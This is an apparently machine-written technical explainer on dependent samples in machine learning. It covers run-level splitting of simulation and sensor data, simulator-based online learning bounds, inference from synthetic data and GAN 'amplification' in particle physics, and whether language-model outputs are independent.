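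The random split pooled the frames and assigned 80% to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. The split by run assigned 37 whole runs to training, five to validation and four to testing. Both splits were repeated after the runs were thinned, and three networks were trained for each setting from different starting weights.

Under the random split, 96% of the test frames have a training frame immediately before or after them, and 64% have both. The fastest vibrations in a molecule like furan, those of the carbon-hydrogen bonds, take about 11 fs per cycle. Averaging the forces 0.5 fs before and after a given moment gives the force of such a vibration with an error of only about 4%. If the neighbouring frames were 5 fs away, the average would have the wrong sign.

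The table gives the range of test errors for the three networks in each setting, as root-mean-square errors of the forces in kcal/(mol Å).

| Frames kept | Random split | Split by run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9 to 9.1 | 13.7 to 14.1 |
| Every third | 9.8 to 19.0 | 13.6 to 14.1 |
| 1% | 23.2 to 26.0 | 23.2 to 25.4 |

With all frames, the random split gave a force error about half as large as the split by run did. The difference was larger for energies, with errors of 1.3 to 2.7 kcal/mol under the random split and 6.0 to 6.3 kcal/mol under the split by run. With 1% of the frames, neighbouring frames are about 50 fs apart, and the force errors from the two splits agree. This is strong evidence that closeness in time caused the difference.

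The error under the random split also fell along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot as the number of frames grew. Chemists often take such a line as a sign that a model is learning properly, and Christensen and von Lilienfeld describe it as the expected behaviour. Under the split by run, the error stopped falling once the data included every third frame, because the remaining frames were too similar to those already included to add information about new runs.

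Tiefenbacher and colleagues then ran 66 new quantum simulations and tested all the networks on them. The two kinds of network performed similarly, and the team concluded that test errors from random splits strongly underestimate the true error.

Over the full 300 fs, errors on the fresh runs were far larger than the test errors from either the random split or the split by run. The fresh runs started with a lower excitation energy and in a different electronic state, and late in these runs the ring often opened and bonds rearranged. In the first 75 fs, though, the networks trained on whole runs had almost exactly the same errors on the fresh runs as on their own test runs.

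The networks were also meant to replace the quantum calculations in new simulations, so the team used them to simulate furan from the same starting points as the 66 reference runs. In the reference runs, furan left its second excited state with a time constant of 17 fs and its first with 65 fs. Two of the three networks trained on a random split of all frames gave about 28 and 73 fs, while the third gave 138 and 92 fs. The six networks trained on whole runs, using either all frames or every third frame, gave 37 to 292 fs for the second state and 67 to 251 fs for the first.

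So the networks with the misleading scores reproduced the dynamics better. Tiefenbacher and colleagues think this is probably because 46 runs are very few. The random split let the networks learn from frames of all 46, while the split by run left them only 37, so the advantage should disappear with more runs. The evidence that random splitting gives better networks is modest, since there were only three networks per setting and they varied a lot, but the networks with misleading scores were clearly not worse. The random-split network with the worst test error also reproduced the dynamics worst, so the biased score could still rank networks trained in the same way.

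A researcher can hold out whole runs to estimate the error and then train the final model on all the runs. The estimate will probably be slightly too high, because the final model is trained on more runs than the tested one.

Tiefenbacher and colleagues advise against generating training data with such computationally demanding quantum simulations. Most of the computing goes into shapes far from the critical ones, where two electronic states come close in energy, and frames so close in time are highly correlated. They recommend active learning and describe the resulting data as uncorrelated. The frames are uncorrelated in the sense that they are not neighbours in time, but letting the learner choose its data creates a different kind of dependence, so the test runs should still come from elsewhere.

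### Flights and pipelines

Recordings of physical systems have the same problem, and two audits from 2026 measured it. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (Shulman, 2026) used 106 recorded flights of a 27-gram drone. A network learned to predict the drone's next state from its current state and motor commands, then predicted whole stretches of flight by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. The experiment had two versions that differed only in their training data. In one, all 16,000 training samples came from flights outside the test set. In the other, 4,000 of the 16,000 came from the 26 test flights.

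Shulman chose the analysis in advance. An earlier exploratory experiment had shown a large gap, but its two training sets were not comparable and its validation data could include test flights. The new rule required an apparent improvement of at least 10% in the position error after one second and a 95% interval that excluded zero.

The error fell from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, an apparent gain of 12.1%. The interval for the difference, −0.0735 to +0.0011 metres, just included zero, so the preregistered result was negative. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the interval also includes an apparent gain of more than 20%. The apparent gains after 0.5 and 2 seconds were 17.8% and 10.4%, with intervals that excluded zero, but Shulman had designated these results as secondary and did not let them overturn the main one.

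Shulman trained 20 networks for each version, which gives 520 pairs of flight and network. But differences between flights accounted for 96% of the variance of the estimated gap, so another 20 networks would hardly have narrowed the interval. The gap was almost zero for the 12 flights in a trefoil pattern and 0.376 metres for a single flight with irregular test signals.

The test was also harsh, because 90.5% of the added samples came from the stretches of flight that the network later had to predict. The gap was still much smaller than for furan. One plausible reason is that the clean training set contained other flights of the same manoeuvres, so it already covered much of what the test required.

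Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims...*, found a much larger gap. An earlier study from the same research programme had reported 100% accuracy at using pressure readings to tell whether a six-metre test pipe carrying air and water had no leak, one leak or two. Suleiman and colleagues obtained 93.3% with the same kind of split as the earlier study. When they tested each of the 15 flow conditions with a model trained only on the other 14, accuracy fell to 59.1%, where guessing would give 33.3%. False alarms rose from zero to 34.1%, and the model missed 10.2% of the leaks. None of the nine classifiers they tried exceeded 61.6% in this second test.

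The original study trained on the first 80% of each 30-second recording and tested on the rest, without shuffling the data. Both sets therefore contained parts of every recording. There was only one recording for each combination of flow condition and leak state, so a model could get the right answer by recognising the recording.

The corrected test changed the split and also withheld the flow speeds that the original model had received as inputs. Suleiman and colleagues ran all four combinations to separate the effects. Changing the split lowered the score by 30.7 percentage points, and removing the flow speeds lowered it by another 3.5.

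The 30.7-point difference reflects both dependence between samples and a change in distribution, since each new flow condition is a new distribution. Without second recordings of the same conditions, we can't tell how well the model would do on a new recording at a familiar condition, but its score would probably lie between 59% and 93%. For a detector that has to work at flow speeds nobody has recorded, 59% is the relevant score.

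### Splitting by run

The remedy is to assign whole runs to training or testing before cutting them into frames or windows. Which runs must stay together depends on the new cases the score is meant to cover.

| What the test set holds out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random frames | Other frames of the same runs |
| The end of each run | The near future of the same runs |
| Whole runs | New runs at familiar settings |
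| All runs with a given setting | New runs at unfamiliar settings |

A random split is therefore correct when the task is to fill in missing frames. It is also correct for independent draws, and *The Information Content of Krylov Observables* (2026), a physics study, splits such draws at random. For simulations on a regular grid of parameter values, the study holds out entire values, because a random split would test only interpolation between neighbouring grid points.

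Runs that start from the same initial condition, or from slightly altered copies of one, belong on the same side of the split until they have had time to diverge. The furan runs are a mild case. They all started from snapshots of one long classical simulation, taken at least 4 picoseconds apart (12 times the length of a run). Treating them as independent is reasonable, but it assumes that snapshots this far apart are uncorrelated. *Scalar-pathway fidelity improves physical accuracy in short-range equivariant interatomic potentials* (2026) uses a random split of snapshots for its main results on a lithium fluoride dataset. As a check, it repeats the test with all snapshots of each parent material on the same side, and the energy and force errors rise.

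Splitting by run is becoming common for molecular simulations. *From Local Atomic Motifs to Thermodynamic State* (2026) holds out about 20% of the trajectories of a simulated metallic glass until the final evaluation. It also keeps trajectories whole during cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn. The study rescales its inputs using only the training data, which is sensible, though Roth found that skipping this precaution barely changed scores.

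When there are very few runs, people sometimes cut them into long pieces. *Hierarchical geometric deep learning enables scalable analysis of molecular dynamics* (2025) holds out whole trajectories for one protein. For another, with five trajectories, it cuts each in half and holds out two of the ten halves. This removes nearly all the test frames' close neighbours from the training set, but the other half of a test trajectory may still be there. The reactive-chemistry benchmark xxMD also splits by time. According to *How simple can you go?* (2025), models have to generalise from one continuous slice of a trajectory to all of it.

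Validation data need the same treatment. Suleiman and colleagues acknowledge tuning their models on randomly chosen windows from the training recordings, which repeats the original mistake on a small scale. Tuning changed the accuracy by only about 2 points, so the mistake did little harm in their case.

Researchers should report the number of independent runs next to the number of frames. For furan, splitting by run gave a test set of roughly 2,500 frames from only four runs. If the loss were a yes-or-no error, Hoeffding's inequality with four independent runs would give a margin of 0.68, which is too wide to be useful. Wrongly treating every frame as independent would give 0.03. Cross-validation by run would use all 46 runs for testing, but the usual error bars would still be too narrow because the models share most of their training data. Across Roth's datasets, nominal 95% intervals calculated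 in the most common way from five-fold cross-validation contained the score on a large held-out set only 55% of the time.

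## Can a simulator make up for dependence in the real data?

In theory, a simulator can make up for dependence in the real data if it is accurate and the task is to predict step by step along one sequence. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) allows the real observations to depend on each other in any way. The learner sees one real sequence, which need not mix or settle into a stable pattern. It can also draw any number of independent runs from a simulator of the real process, and these supply the independence that the real data lack.

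### Predicting in sequence

Suppose the teacher's students now arrive one at a time. In each of T rounds, the teacher sees a grade, predicts pass or fail, and then learns the result. Online learning theory uses regret instead of risk. Regret is the number of mistakes the teacher makes minus the number that the best single model in the model class would have made on the same sequence. If regret grows more slowly than T, the teacher's error rate approaches that of the best model.

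For a finite class, low regret is possible without any assumption about the sequence. If one of the 101 whole-number thresholds is always right, the teacher can take a majority vote of the thresholds that no result has yet contradicted. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the teacher makes at most six. If no threshold is always right, the teacher can give each one a weight, cut that weight by about 3% after each wrong answer, and follow a threshold picked at random in proportion to the weights. By a theorem in Shalev-Shwartz's lecture notes *Online Learning* (2011), the teacher then makes on average at most 152 more mistakes than the best threshold over 10,000 students.

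Predicting with the threshold that best fits the past works well on i.i.d. data, but it is much riskier than the majority vote. Suppose 100 students with grades 1 to 100 arrive in increasing order of grade, and all fail. A teacher who always uses the lowest threshold consistent with the results so far predicts a pass every time and makes 100 mistakes. If the same students arrived in random order, this teacher would be wrong only when a grade was higher than all earlier ones, about five times on average. The majority vote makes at most one mistake on the rising sequence.

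The vote needs a finite list, but there are infinitely many real-valued thresholds. An opponent can choose each grade as the midpoint of the remaining range, as in the earlier example of adaptive data, and declare every prediction wrong. Sutherland and Hu (2025) use this strategy in *Online Learning* to show that the teacher can be wrong in every round while the best threshold is never wrong. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an opponent can force in this way. It is infinite for thresholds, although their VC dimension is 1. According to *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025), classes with a finite Littlestone dimension are somewhat contrived.

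Real students are unlikely to arrive in such a malicious order. A simulator can tell the learner which orders are likely.

### How close the simulator must be

Let P* be the joint distribution of the T real inputs, here the grades, and P the distribution of a complete simulated run. Voitovych and colleagues call the real process simulatable if the learner can sample from a P that approximates P*. They measure the approximation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

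KL(P* ‖ P) = E[log₂(P*(X) / P(X))],

where X is a real sequence and the result is in bits. The divergence is infinite if the real process has some chance of doing something that the simulator never does.

Small errors add up because the divergence is measured over the whole sequence. Suppose each real state is a known function of the previous one plus Gaussian noise, and the simulator's prediction of the next state is always off by 0.4% of the noise's standard deviation. Over 10,000 steps, the divergence is about 0.1 bits. If the prediction is off by 10%, it is about 72 bits.

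The students' results (the labels) must also follow a rule f* fixed in advance, so the same grade always leads to the same result, whatever the teacher predicted and whichever students come later.

### From simulated runs to a finite list

The first algorithm uses an unconditional simulator, which can only produce complete runs from the beginning. The algorithm assumes that f* belongs to the hypothesis class, so its regret equals the number of mistakes it makes. Its basic form works as follows.

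1. Run the simulator N times and keep one input from each run, at a step chosen at random. These N inputs are i.i.d., however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other.
2. List every labelling that the class can produce on the N inputs. For a class of VC dimension d there are at most about N^d, and for thresholds there are N + 1.
3. Train a model on each labelling as if it were the truth. The paper does this with a majority vote of three well-fitting models.
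4. Start the real sequence and predict with weights over this finite list, as the teacher did with 101 thresholds.

One of the labellings agrees with f*, so the list contains a model trained on the correct answers before the learner has seen any real results. By ordinary learning theory for i.i.d. data, that model is wrong on a random simulated input with probability about d/N. The expected number of mistakes over a simulated run is the sum of the error probabilities at its T steps, even if the steps are dependent, so the model makes about dT/N mistakes per run on average.

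Using weights to find that model adds roughly the logarithm of the list's length to the regret. With an exact simulator and N = T, the regret is therefore of order d log T.

An inexact simulator requires a longer list. If a real sequence is r times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the learner needs about r times as many simulated inputs to be safe. Because r is unknown in advance, the full algorithm builds several lists, each from about the square of the number of inputs used for the previous one. A million runs give lists built from about 5, 26, 707 and 500,000 inputs, and each list gets an equal share of the starting weight. The penalty for a longer list grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and squaring that number only doubles its logarithm. Using the next list up from the size needed therefore makes the penalty at most about twice as large as necessary.

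Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

d log T + dT/N + d·KL + T·KL / log(1 + N/T).

For 10,000 rounds, a VC dimension of 10, a million simulated runs and a divergence of 0.1 bits, the four terms are 133, 0.1, 1 and 150, with logarithms to base 2. The total is about 284 mistakes, or 3% of the rounds. The theorem does not give the constant, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

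The term of 150 is an average over very unequal outcomes. The simulated inputs cover a real sequence well unless that sequence is more than about N/T = 100 times as likely in reality as in the simulator. With a divergence of 0.1 bits, this can happen with a probability of about 1.5%, and the learner could then be wrong in all 10,000 rounds. Extra runs reduce the term slowly. A billion runs would lower it from 150 to 60, and lowering it to the size of the divergence would take T·2^T runs, a number with about 3,000 digits.

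Voitovych and colleagues prove that no algorithm restricted to complete runs can do much better for every class. In one version of their example, a particular sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a simulated run but a one-in-200 chance in a real one. The divergence is only about 0.05 bits. There is a 37% chance that a million simulated runs do not include the sequence. If it then occurs in reality, the learner can only guess its grades, which follow the halving pattern.

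### Why continuing from the observed past helps

Voitovych and colleagues use thresholds to show that the list method fails if no model in the class is perfect, even with an exact simulator.

We can divide the range of grades into a million intervals. For each interval, we fix a sequence of 10,000 grades that follows the halving pattern and a pass mark inside the interval that agrees with it. The real process picks an interval at random and presents its sequence. Each sequence has a threshold that is always right, but no single threshold is right for all intervals.

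A learner with a million complete runs has a 37% chance of never having seen the actual sequence. It then gets half of the results wrong, so it makes about 1,800 mistakes on average, while the best threshold makes none. No fixed number of runs is enough for every process, because a process with more intervals causes the same failure. The construction fails when f* is a threshold, because the single pass mark lies in one interval, and in every other interval all students pass or all fail.

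A conditional simulator takes the inputs observed so far and generates the ones that follow. In this example, the first grade reveals the interval, so the simulator can produce the other 9,999 grades. A threshold can divide 10,000 grades in only 10,001 ways, so a majority vote makes at most 13 mistakes.

For processes whose future is uncertain, the second algorithm repeats the following steps in every round.

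1. Simulate many continuations of the inputs seen so far.
2. Toss a fair coin for the result of every future student in each continuation.
3. Assume that the current student passes, and find the model that best fits the real past results, the assumed pass and the coin tosses together.
4. Do the same on the assumption that the student fails.
5. Predict a pass with a probability that depends on how much better the first fit is than the second, averaged over the continuations.

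The invented results keep the learner from committing to a model merely because it fits the past. Consider the rising sequence of 100 failing students, and a simulator that reproduces the order of the grades. Assuming that the current student passes forces the threshold down to that student's grade, while assuming a fail leaves the threshold free to fit some of the random future results, so the second assumption nearly always fits better. In the simplest version of the rule, the learner predicts a pass for the first student with a probability of 4% and makes about 7.5 mistakes over the sequence, compared with 100 for the rule that followed the lowest consistent threshold.

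The full version uses an exponential average in the last step, which limits the damage from an inexact simulator. It also divides the rounds into blocks and simulates only to the end of the current block, because a long continuation drifts away from reality. Its expected regret, again up to a constant, is at most

√(dT(1 + KL)).

In the worked example this is about 330, slightly more than before, but the algorithm no longer needs a perfect model. The bound also remains useful with a much worse simulator. At a divergence of 72 bits, it allows about 2,700 more mistakes than the best model makes, while the bound for complete runs exceeds 10,000 and is useless. Some dependence on the divergence is unavoidable, because for thresholds no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(T·KL).

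The simulator does not even need the parameters of the real process. Suppose each state is an unknown coefficient a times the previous state, plus Gaussian noise of known size. A simulator can draw a from a wide bell curve and run the system with it. To continue from observed states, it updates the distribution of a on those states and simulates forward. For one state variable, the divergence grows only like log T, which is about 13 bits at 10,000 steps, so the regret bound is roughly 1,200. The result holds for any class of finite VC dimension and includes a = 1, the random walk that never mixes, whereas the results for linear systems in the section on weakened guarantees concerned only the estimate of a.

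Many simulators cannot easily continue from a given set of outputs. If a simulator has hidden variables, continuing means first inferring which hidden values could have produced those outputs, much as one might infer the angle of a throw from its distance.

### Any process that a fast program can generate

Even without a simulator for the process at hand, the learner can use a universal one.

1. Draw a program length n, with probability proportional to 1/n².
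2. Write down n random bits and treat them as a program.
3. Run the program on further random bits for a fixed time, and use whatever it prints as the simulated sequence.

Most of these programs print nothing useful, but if a K-bit program generates the real process within the time limit, the universal simulator picks it with probability about 1/(K²·2^K). No sequence is then more than about K²·2^K times as likely in reality as in the simulator. The smallest such K is the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of the process.

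Voitovych and colleagues use this simulator in the list method and obtain one algorithm for all such processes. If f* is in the class, its regret is of order

d log T + d·K²·2^K.

The second term does not depend on T, so the error rate falls to zero as T grows for every process that a polynomial-time program can sample. This includes every practical simulator, even those that produce strongly dependent states.

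The term is enormous, however. Even for a 20-bit program, which is too short to do anything interesting, K²·2^K is about 420 million. Another version of the algorithm replaces this factor with K, but its running time grows exponentially with T. The theorem therefore shows that learning is possible in principle, but it has no direct use for a dataset of realistic size.

Continuing from the observed past would improve the result. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can do this for the universal simulator, because the real process might be a secure pseudorandom generator, whose next output nobody can predict efficiently. The list method avoids this problem because it only has to predict the outcome for each input, not the input itself.

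### What it costs and what it excludes

The list method is slow even with a good simulator. On 500,000 inputs, real-valued thresholds have only 500,001 labellings, but a class of VC dimension 10 can have up to about 10⁵¹, so nobody could run the worked example. Voitovych and colleagues prove that, for learners limited to complete runs, computation must grow exponentially with the VC dimension in the worst case, even if a subroutine finds the best-fitting model instantly. This extends Hazan and Koren's result, described in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026), that such a subroutine does not make online learning tractable even for finite classes. The conditional algorithm uses the same subroutine and takes polynomial time, which is the strongest practical reason to prefer a simulator that can continue from the past.

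A conditional simulator permits labels that depend on earlier inputs, labels and predictions, but not on future inputs. This excludes some common forecasting problems. Suppose the inputs follow a random path through the halving pattern, and each label records whether the next input will be higher. Some threshold fits the entire sequence in hindsight, but each label is a fresh coin toss, so even a learner that knows the exact distribution of the inputs is wrong half the time. The inputs also must not react to the labels or the learner's predictions, so the guarantee does not cover reinforcement learning.

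Smoothed online learning requires that the next input, given the past, is never too concentrated on a few values, and it can allow labels chosen by an opponent. In *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024) assume this condition and that the class contains the true function. They show that choosing the function that best fits the past data then gives an error of order √(cT) for the squared loss, up to logarithms, where c measures how hard the class is to learn from i.i.d. data. They also prove that this method does worse than on i.i.d. data. The rising sequence of grades violates the smoothness condition, because each grade determines the next, but a simulator can easily reproduce the sequence. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for i.i.d.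 inputs with labels chosen by an opponent, with a regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms.

Voitovych and colleagues prove bounds that depend on the VC dimension, as in the i.i.d. case, and describe their results as recovering the classical guarantees. But their bounds limit mistakes on the sequence that occurs, whereas the classical guarantee bounds the risk on a new case. Shalev-Shwartz points out that a learner shown the same example in every round will make few mistakes without learning which model is right.

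## Are samples from a trained generative model i.i.d., and from what distribution?

Samples from a trained generative model are i.i.d. if each one starts from fresh random noise, but they come from the model's distribution, not the one that produced its training data. Anyone who uses them to learn about the original distribution has to treat them as dependent, because they all share errors that come from the same training set.

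A learned generator, such as a diffusion model for images or a language model, is a simulator that learns its rules from data, whereas a programmer writes the ball-throwing simulator's rules from known physics. After training, the network's weights stay fixed and each output is a function of fresh random numbers, so the proof that separate runs of a simulator are i.i.d. applies without change. The distribution depends on both the weights and the sampling settings, so both must stay fixed for the whole batch.

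If the training set is also treated as random, the samples are i.i.d. only given the training set, which corresponds to the coin drawn from the bag in the earlier example. A different training set would have produced a slightly different generator, with a slightly different error affecting all of its samples.

### The part of the error that more samples cannot remove

Suppose we have n real values with mean μ and variance σ². We fit a Gaussian, with σ known and the mean set to the average of the real values. We then draw m synthetic values from it and use their average to estimate μ.

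1. Given the fitted Gaussian, the synthetic average varies around the fitted mean with variance σ²/m.
2. The fitted mean varies around μ with variance σ²/n, because it is an average of n real values.
3. The noise used for sampling is independent of the fit, so the two variances add up to σ²(1/m + 1/n).

Generating more data shrinks the first term, but only more real data can shrink the second. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023, *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*) derive the same formula for any estimate whose error on real data falls like 1/√n, if the generator is a correct model with a fixed set of parameters. An analyst who treats the synthetic values as real reports a standard error of σ/√m. The true standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + m/n), a correction they credit to Raab and colleagues.

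With 1,000 real values and a million synthetic ones, that factor is 31.6. The analyst reports a standard error of 0.001σ when the true one is 0.032σ. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 reported standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is 0.062 true standard errors, so it covers μ about 5% of the time.

The design effect gives the same answer. Any two synthetic values share the error of the fitted mean, so their correlation is about 0.001. Over a million values, this small correlation produces a design effect of about 1,000 and an effective sample size of 999. No test on the synthetic file can reveal the shared error, as with any cause that all the records share.

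One remedy is to release several synthetic datasets. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes the classical version, which draws new generator parameters from their posterior distribution for each dataset. The differences between the datasets then reflect uncertainty about those parameters. Decruyenaere and colleagues study single datasets instead, because releasing more raises the risk of revealing information about a real person.

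### Synthetic tables analysed as if they were real

Hospitals and statistical offices make synthetic tables so that researchers can work without seeing anyone's records. Decruyenaere and colleagues tested what happens when researchers analyse such tables in the usual way. In one experiment they treated 45,222 census records as the whole population, so they knew the true values. They drew 5,000 records, trained a generator on them, produced 5,000 synthetic records and calculated 95% intervals. They repeated the whole procedure 200 times.

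One generator was Synthpop, a statistical package that models the columns one after another. The other was CTGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), run with its default settings. In a GAN, one neural network produces fake records while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value before and after the correction (a factor of √2 here).

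| Data analysed | Mean age, usual interval | Mean age, corrected | Effect of age on income, usual interval | Effect of age on income, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

The Synthpop figure for mean age almost exactly matches the variance formula's prediction that an interval too narrow by a factor of √2 should cover the truth 83.4% of the time. CTGAN is much worse, since a researcher using CTGAN data to test a true statement about mean age at the 5% level would wrongly reject it about 88% of the time, and the correction hardly helps.

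The formula fails for CTGAN because it assumes that the generator's error falls like 1/√n. Deep generators are trained to match the data overall, which doesn't ensure that any particular average is accurate. In a simulated medical study, increasing the number of patients from 50 to 5,000 made the standard error of the mean age about ten times smaller with real data, but barely changed it with data from CTGAN at its default settings. The usual confidence interval still narrows as the dataset grows, so it understates the uncertainty by more.

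In a follow-up, *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) correct the data after generation.

1. Generate a very large sample, for example a million values, and calculate its average. This is practically the generator's own mean.
2. Subtract that number from the average of the real data.
3. Add the difference to every synthetic value that will be released.

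The generator's mean now equals the real average, and the formula σ²(1/m + 1/n) holds again. In their simulation, the standard error fell at about the normal rate once more. They also tried the method on a stroke trial, treating its 19,285 complete records as the population and using samples of 500 to estimate aspirin's effect on the risk of death. In the first 15 repetitions, seven of the intervals from unrepaired synthetic data missed the true difference, while none from the repaired data did.

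The repair requires whoever makes the data to know which quantities people will estimate and to correct for each one. It also recovers only the information in the real data. In the census example, intervals from a million repaired records were about as long as those from the real records, which is the best one can hope for when the generator uses no other information.

A generator such as a language model can add information to a small real dataset, because it was trained on far more text than the few hundred labelled examples a researcher may have. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) combines a language model's output with real data in a way that corrects for the model's errors. The resulting confidence intervals kept their stated coverage in all eight tasks and were narrower than those from competing estimates in seven. The gains were largest when labelled data were scarcest.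 Estimates from the synthetic data alone were badly biased.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead measures a generator's errors on earlier tasks. Suppose a pollster has both real and simulated answers to 50 past questions. If a new question is exchangeable with the old ones, the past errors show how wide the interval around its simulated answer must be. The guarantee therefore depends on the judgement that the questions are exchangeable, much as the teacher's guarantee depended on a judgement about records.

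### Do generated events add statistical power?

Since 2020, particle physicists have argued about the related question of whether a large sample from a generator carries more information than the data the generator was trained on. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) need enormous numbers of simulated collisions, called events, and the full simulation takes a lot of computing. A generator trained on a modest number of simulated events can produce more of them much faster.

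Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, found that points generated by a GAN can describe the true distribution better than the points it was trained on. In their simplest test, they trained a GAN on 100 points from a distribution with two equal peaks. They divided the line into intervals of equal true probability, estimated the probability of each interval from the generated points, and compared the average squared error with that of real samples of various sizes. The 10,000 generated points were as accurate as 150 to 500 real ones, depending on whether they used 10, 20 or 50 intervals. The ratio of this number to the size of the training set, which they call the amplification factor, was above five for 50 intervals.

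The factor grew when the data were sparse, reaching about 25 in five dimensions with 500 training points and 7,776 cells, but only after the GAN had generated more than 100,000 points. The comparison favors the GAN because a histogram of 500 points leaves at least 7,276 of those cells empty, and almost any reasonable smooth estimate does better.

### How smoothness adds information

These gains don't contradict the variance formula, under which a million synthetic values were worth 999 real ones, because the quantity being estimated is different. *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses the same fitted Gaussian. The true distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, there are 1,000 training events, and the goal is to estimate the probability of a value between 0 and 0.5, which is 0.19.

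Counting how many of the 1,000 events fall in the interval estimates its probability with a standard error of 0.012. Alternatively, one can fit the mean, keep the standard deviation at 1, and generate events from the fitted curve until the sampling noise is negligible. The remaining error, from the fitted mean, shifts the estimate by about 0.0015. Getting that precision by counting would take about 70,000 real events, so the amplification factor is about 70.

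The gain comes from assuming that the curve is Gaussian. Counting uses only whether each event is inside the interval, while the fit also uses each event's exact position, because the curve's formula relates every position to the answer. The fit doesn't improve the estimate of the mean, because the plain average already uses the events as well as possible.

The Gaussian assumption can also be wrong. Suppose the real distribution is a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has a sharper peak. The true probability is 0.25, but the fitted Gaussian gives 0.19 however many events we generate from it. Estimating the probability directly from the 1,000 real events would give about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.014.

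A neural network's architecture and training favour smooth functions, which is a weaker assumption than assuming an exact formula. As expected, the GAN in the two-peak test did less well than a fit that assumed the two peaks were Gaussian. That fit turned 100 points into the equivalent of 300 to 1,000. The lecture notes *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) describe this preference for smoothness as an implicit bias with a positive effect. Smoothness is often a well-founded assumption in physics, because theory limits how narrow a peak can be.

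### The case against amplification

Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, argue that generated events cannot improve on the events used for training. Let θ be the physical quantity of interest, such as the mass of the top quark. The value of θ affects the training events, the training events affect the generator, and the generator alone determines the distribution of the generated events. So

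P(training events, generator, generated events | θ) = P(training events | θ) × P(generator | training events) × P(generated events | generator).

To compare two candidate values of θ, we divide this probability for one value by that for the other. The last two factors do not contain θ, so they cancel. This leaves the ratio for the training events alone, so the generated events have no effect on which value looks more likely.

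In their example, the simulator runs with a top quark mass of 173 GeV (a unit of energy also used for mass), and the sample happens to fit 175 GeV about as well as 173 GeV. Events from a generator trained on that sample cannot show which mass the simulator used, however many are produced.

Their theorem is more general, and its proof takes one step. Training a generator on the available events and analysing its output is one way of analysing those events, so it cannot do better than the best possible analysis of them.

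The two papers are compatible. The theorem concerns the best possible analysis, whereas Butter and colleagues improved a histogram, which ignores smoothness. Matchev and colleagues accept that a generator can help a suboptimal analysis. In their example, an analysis discards half of its events for no reason, and a large generated sample makes up for the loss, giving an amplification factor of two.

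Their practical objections are harder to answer. Many smooth curves fit the same events, and nothing guarantees that the generator's curve is the right one. Physicists already smooth their data during the analysis, where they can account for the uncertainty this adds. If they started from generated events, they would be smoothing data that the generator had already smoothed. An amplification factor is also useful only if it is known in advance. Butter and colleagues could calculate theirs because they had chosen the true distribution.

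### What later work found

Bahl and colleagues address this last objection by training several networks, or one network with a probability distribution over its weights, and measuring how much the resulting estimates differ. They use this spread to estimate the generator's own error, then derive the amplification factor by calculating how many real events would have a sampling error of that size. Errors that all the networks share do not appear in the spread, and they warn that the estimate can be too optimistic when the training set is small.

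They tested the method on simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks, with about 500,000 training events. In one test, they checked for any difference between generated and true events. By that standard, the best networks had an amplification factor of about 0.1 and a standard transformer had about 0.01, so an unlimited supply of events from the transformer was equivalent to only about 5,000 true ones. In one sparse region at high energies, the best network reached a factor of about 2, which they confirmed with a separate set of 8 million true events. For collisions with four additional jets (sprays of particles), they estimated a factor of about 10 in the same region but had too few true events to check it.

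The generators did well in only some sparse regions. In a test on artificial ring-shaped data, the factor at the outer edge was below one in two dimensions and close to zero in four. At the edge, a network has to extrapolate rather than interpolate between training events.

Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026), in *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, train a network to imitate the amplitude, the function in the theory that determines how likely each kind of collision is. The slow program supplies the function's exact value at every training point, whereas a generator has to infer the probabilities from the density of the training events. For collisions that produce a Z boson and one or more gluons, they found large amplification in the sparse tails, and they conclude that the approach far outperforms current generative networks. Matchev and colleagues' theorem still applies, but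 these training data are much more informative than a random sample of the same size.

### Separate answers and lists from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the system selects one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. Whether two outputs are independent therefore depends on whether one is in the other's input.

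Suppose the teacher wants 1,000 artificial homework grades. If the teacher sends the same prompt in 1,000 new conversations, the answers are i.i.d. given the model and the prompt. If the teacher asks for all the grades in one answer, or for one more grade at a time in the same conversation, each grade depends on those before it because the earlier grades stay in the input.

Samples can be independent and still come from a distribution far from the intended one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model by requesting random values in five formats, with 200 separate calls for each. In every format the results were far from uniform because the model returned one value too often. When told to avoid that value, it did so but returned another too often instead.

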